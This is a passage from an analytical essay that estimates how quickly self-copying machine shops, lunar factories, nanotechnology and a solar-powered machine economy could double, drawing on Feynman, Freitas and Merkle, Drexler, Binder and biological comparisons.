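Energy would also slow the Autofac down. It draws 3 kilowatts, so a copy takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours, or 180 megajoules per kilogram, which is 14 times the energy used to make the steel. If the electricity came from solar panels with an energy payback time of a year, the whole system would take at least about eight months to double, however fast the machines cut metal.

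Control was the other open problem in 2024. A commenter on Feynman's post had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Robots there could run for six hours or more without help, but people still changed the cutting tools, cleared tangled metal shavings and remeasured parts. Feynman agreed that this was the state of the art and expected robot arms with better AI to do those jobs. His plan also requires each Autofac to ask for human help less and less often as their number grows, which he hopes will happen but says he can't prove. A scenario of full automation assumes this problem is solved.

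The idea of a self-copying machine shop is older than capable AI. According to Freitas and Merkle, in 1980 William Bradley worked out a self-copying machine shop that people would operate by remote control.

### Designs for whole factories

Other designs from that period try to include the mining and smelting that an Autofac leaves out. In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, the chapter *Replicating systems concepts* proposes an automated factory on the Moon. People could reprogram it remotely, and its copies could copy themselves in turn. The factory would weigh 100 tonnes and take a year to copy itself. To prove that it could, engineers would have to list every screw, spring and washer in it and show that its machines could make each one in time.

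Another lunar design, in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), doubles its output six times in less than two years, or about every four months. It relies on some equipment from Earth.

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a spacecraft that would travel to another star and build copies of itself there. Each generation would take about 1,000 years, even with manufacturing about ten times better than in 1980. Centauri Dreams' *Via Nanotechnology to the Stars* (2005) gives 500 years for a factory to build each new probe, and Freitas and Merkle list 54 years. These figures probably cover different parts of the cycle.

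Freitas and Merkle plotted the time that 126 species and nine real or proposed machines take to copy themselves. The masses span almost 20 powers of ten. Their trend line is

*t* = 206 days × *M*^(1/4),

where *M* is the mass in kilograms. A machine 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long.

| Replicator | Mass | Time from its designers | Time from the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt's desert machines | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 1.2 years |
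| Feynman's Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | 1.5 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |

*Freitas and Merkle's chart does not include the Autofac. The time for the probe is the one they use.*

These machines lie close to the line on a chart that covers so many sizes, but the formula can be wrong by a factor of ten or more for any one of them. It also fails for a whole economy. People have made roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of buildings, roads and machines, and the formula predicts that this stock would take more than 3,000 years to double. Binder estimates about one year, because an economy consists of many factories that work at the same time. The doubling time depends on the size of each machine and the distance between them, not on their total mass.

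All the designs in the table exist only on paper. Suthakorn and Chirikjian did build a LEGO robot that assembles copies of itself much faster than the trend line predicts, but it is simple and doesn't make its own parts. Freitas and Merkle reasonably conclude that replication time depends on how much of the work the machine does itself, as well as on its mass.

### The argument from living things

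Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, use organisms to estimate how fast robots could eventually double. Bacteria can double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days. Rats are stronger and cleverer, and their numbers can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks. Carl Shulman makes a similar argument on 80,000 Hours, citing cyanobacteria, which double in 12 hours, and duckweed, a tiny floating plant that doubles in a couple of days.

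These examples prove that physical things can copy themselves this quickly, including their brains and bodies, but not that something able to rebuild an industrial economy could do the same.

One difference is that flies eat rotting fruit and rats eat grain, so plants have already done much of the chemical work for them. A fly is like an Autofac supplied with ready-made parts. Its doubling time would be much longer if the calculation included the orchard that grows the fruit. Duckweed and cyanobacteria are better comparisons because they live on sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. But even they take in elements that water or air has already separated and carried to them, while a copper mine has to extract its metal from solid rock.

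Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, keep a large structure stable or move energy over long distances. No organism makes steel or computer chips either. Forethought suggests that fast replicators could start by making simple products. Instincts might later make them stop copying themselves and build more complex machines, or they might take instructions from AIs.

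This would work like Feynman's plan to scale up at the end. If small replicators could make their own weight in steel mills every week, it wouldn't matter that steel mills copy themselves slowly. But the argument depends on a replicator that can make steel mills, and biology has no example of one.

Large organisms also grow more slowly than small ones. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, asked whether this means that a complicated machine economy would take years to double. Shulman accepts that the trend is real but attributes much of it to the energy animals use to find food. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger in six weeks than adult wild chickens, which have to search for their meals. Humans are slow to reproduce partly because each child has to learn for years, whereas a trained AI can be copied in full.

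A farm chick grows from roughly 40 grams to almost 3 kilograms in six weeks, or about one doubling a week, so a fairly large body can grow quickly if it has enough food. Reproduction takes longer, because a hen needs about four months before it lays eggs. The feed also comes from crops that take months to grow. The chicken is therefore good evidence that size alone need not slow growth much, but weak evidence that a large system can get its own raw materials that fast.

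Freitas and Merkle give another reason for the trend, which Shulman doesn't mention. Animals distribute food and oxygen through branching networks of vessels, and an animal 10,000 times heavier than another takes in only about 1,000 times as much energy. Economies have networks too, such as the long power line that took most of the energy in Binder's solar design.

Organisms' growth rates aren't an upper limit for machines, though. Evolution favours animals that survive droughts, predators and disease, not just those that grow fastest, so machines that didn't face these threats might copy themselves faster than any organism of their size.

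### Building atom by atom

The engineer Eric Drexler extended the scaling argument to molecular machines. If a metre-long robot arm can swing back and forth once a second, an arm 100 nanometres long, moving at the same speed, could do it ten million times a second. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed atomically precise manufacturing, in which factories full of such arms would put every atom in a chosen position by pressing reactive molecules together. One of his designs was a desktop factory that would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of products an hour.

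The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he argued that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms themselves, which would make them too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his machines would not pick up single atoms with fingers but would guide whole molecules into place, as ribosomes do when they make proteins in living cells. Smalley answered that this kind of chemistry needs water, and that life has never used it to make steel, aluminium or silicon crystals.

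Drexler's reply answers the objection about fingers but not the one about materials. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build precise structures, but they use only a small set of ready-made parts. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing, concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories would be, and called for experiments. No one has built such a factory yet.

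Freitas and Merkle are more optimistic and expect machines of this kind to copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes). Twenty doublings, enough for a millionfold increase, would then take five and a half hours (the book gives 2.5 days, evidently a mistake). Their design for a molecular assembler is at least 1,000 times slower than organisms of the same mass, but they think better designs could be 10 to 100 times faster than organisms.

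### Power for the smallest machines

Binder's objection applies even if all the chemistry works. A nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and power lines, and smaller machinery doesn't make these much lighter. Batteries store energy in chemical bonds, and making their materials also takes energy because it changes chemical bonds. A battery usually takes much more energy to make than it can hold, unless its main ingredient takes almost no energy to obtain, like iron ore. Wires still need a certain amount of metal to carry a current over a given distance. Such an economy would face the same limit as his ordinary solar design, which takes about two weeks to double.

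The limit is looser if the energy supply sits next to its factories and has no batteries. Binder's design then doubles in nine days, including the factories and processing delays. If nanotechnology also made the factories and the film lighter, he can't rule out an energy supply that doubles in several days.

A short calculation shows how light such a system would have to be. Suppose a square metre of solar collector delivers 50 watts, averaged over day and night, and making a kilogram of material takes 30 megajoules, about the theoretical minimum for aluminium. If all the energy goes into copying, the doubling time depends only on the system's weight per square metre of collector, including its machines and buildings.

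| Weight per square metre of collector | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| 100 grams | 12 hours |
| 1 kilogram | 5 days |
| 10 kilograms | 7 weeks |
| 100 kilograms | 16 months |

Binder's film alone weighs about 100 grams per square metre. For the economy to double in a week, everything else it needed to copy itself, including robots, furnaces and chip plants, would have to weigh little more than a kilogram per square metre of film. Very small machines might make this possible because they make their own weight in products so quickly that the economy would need few of them.

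If building them took 30 megajoules per kilogram, machines that doubled every 17 minutes would use about 20 kilowatts for each kilogram of their weight, and a square metre of solar collector could power only 2.4 grams of them. They could keep up that pace briefly on a rich source of fuel, as bacteria do in a jar of broth. Drexler's desktop factory was also designed to run on ready-made chemicals, such as acetone. Once the fuel ran out, the supply of sunlight would limit how fast the machines could multiply.

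### Which limits matter first

The main limits on growth today are the amount of machinery that production needs, construction lags and, without fossil fuels, the energy payback time of solar farms. Cheaper designs and falling costs could ease these limits without nanotechnology. The speed of a molecular arm and the minimum energy needed to make a material have no effect on growth today.

Once the economy doubles in a few months or less, the time that chips spend in the factory and goods spend in transit matters more. Smaller machines would shorten neither by much, so the five weeks for an Autofac is a poor guide to the whole economy. Batteries and power lines become the main limit at a doubling time of around two weeks. The weight of the collectors matters only at shorter doubling times, when an economy would already have to make almost everything close to where it is used.
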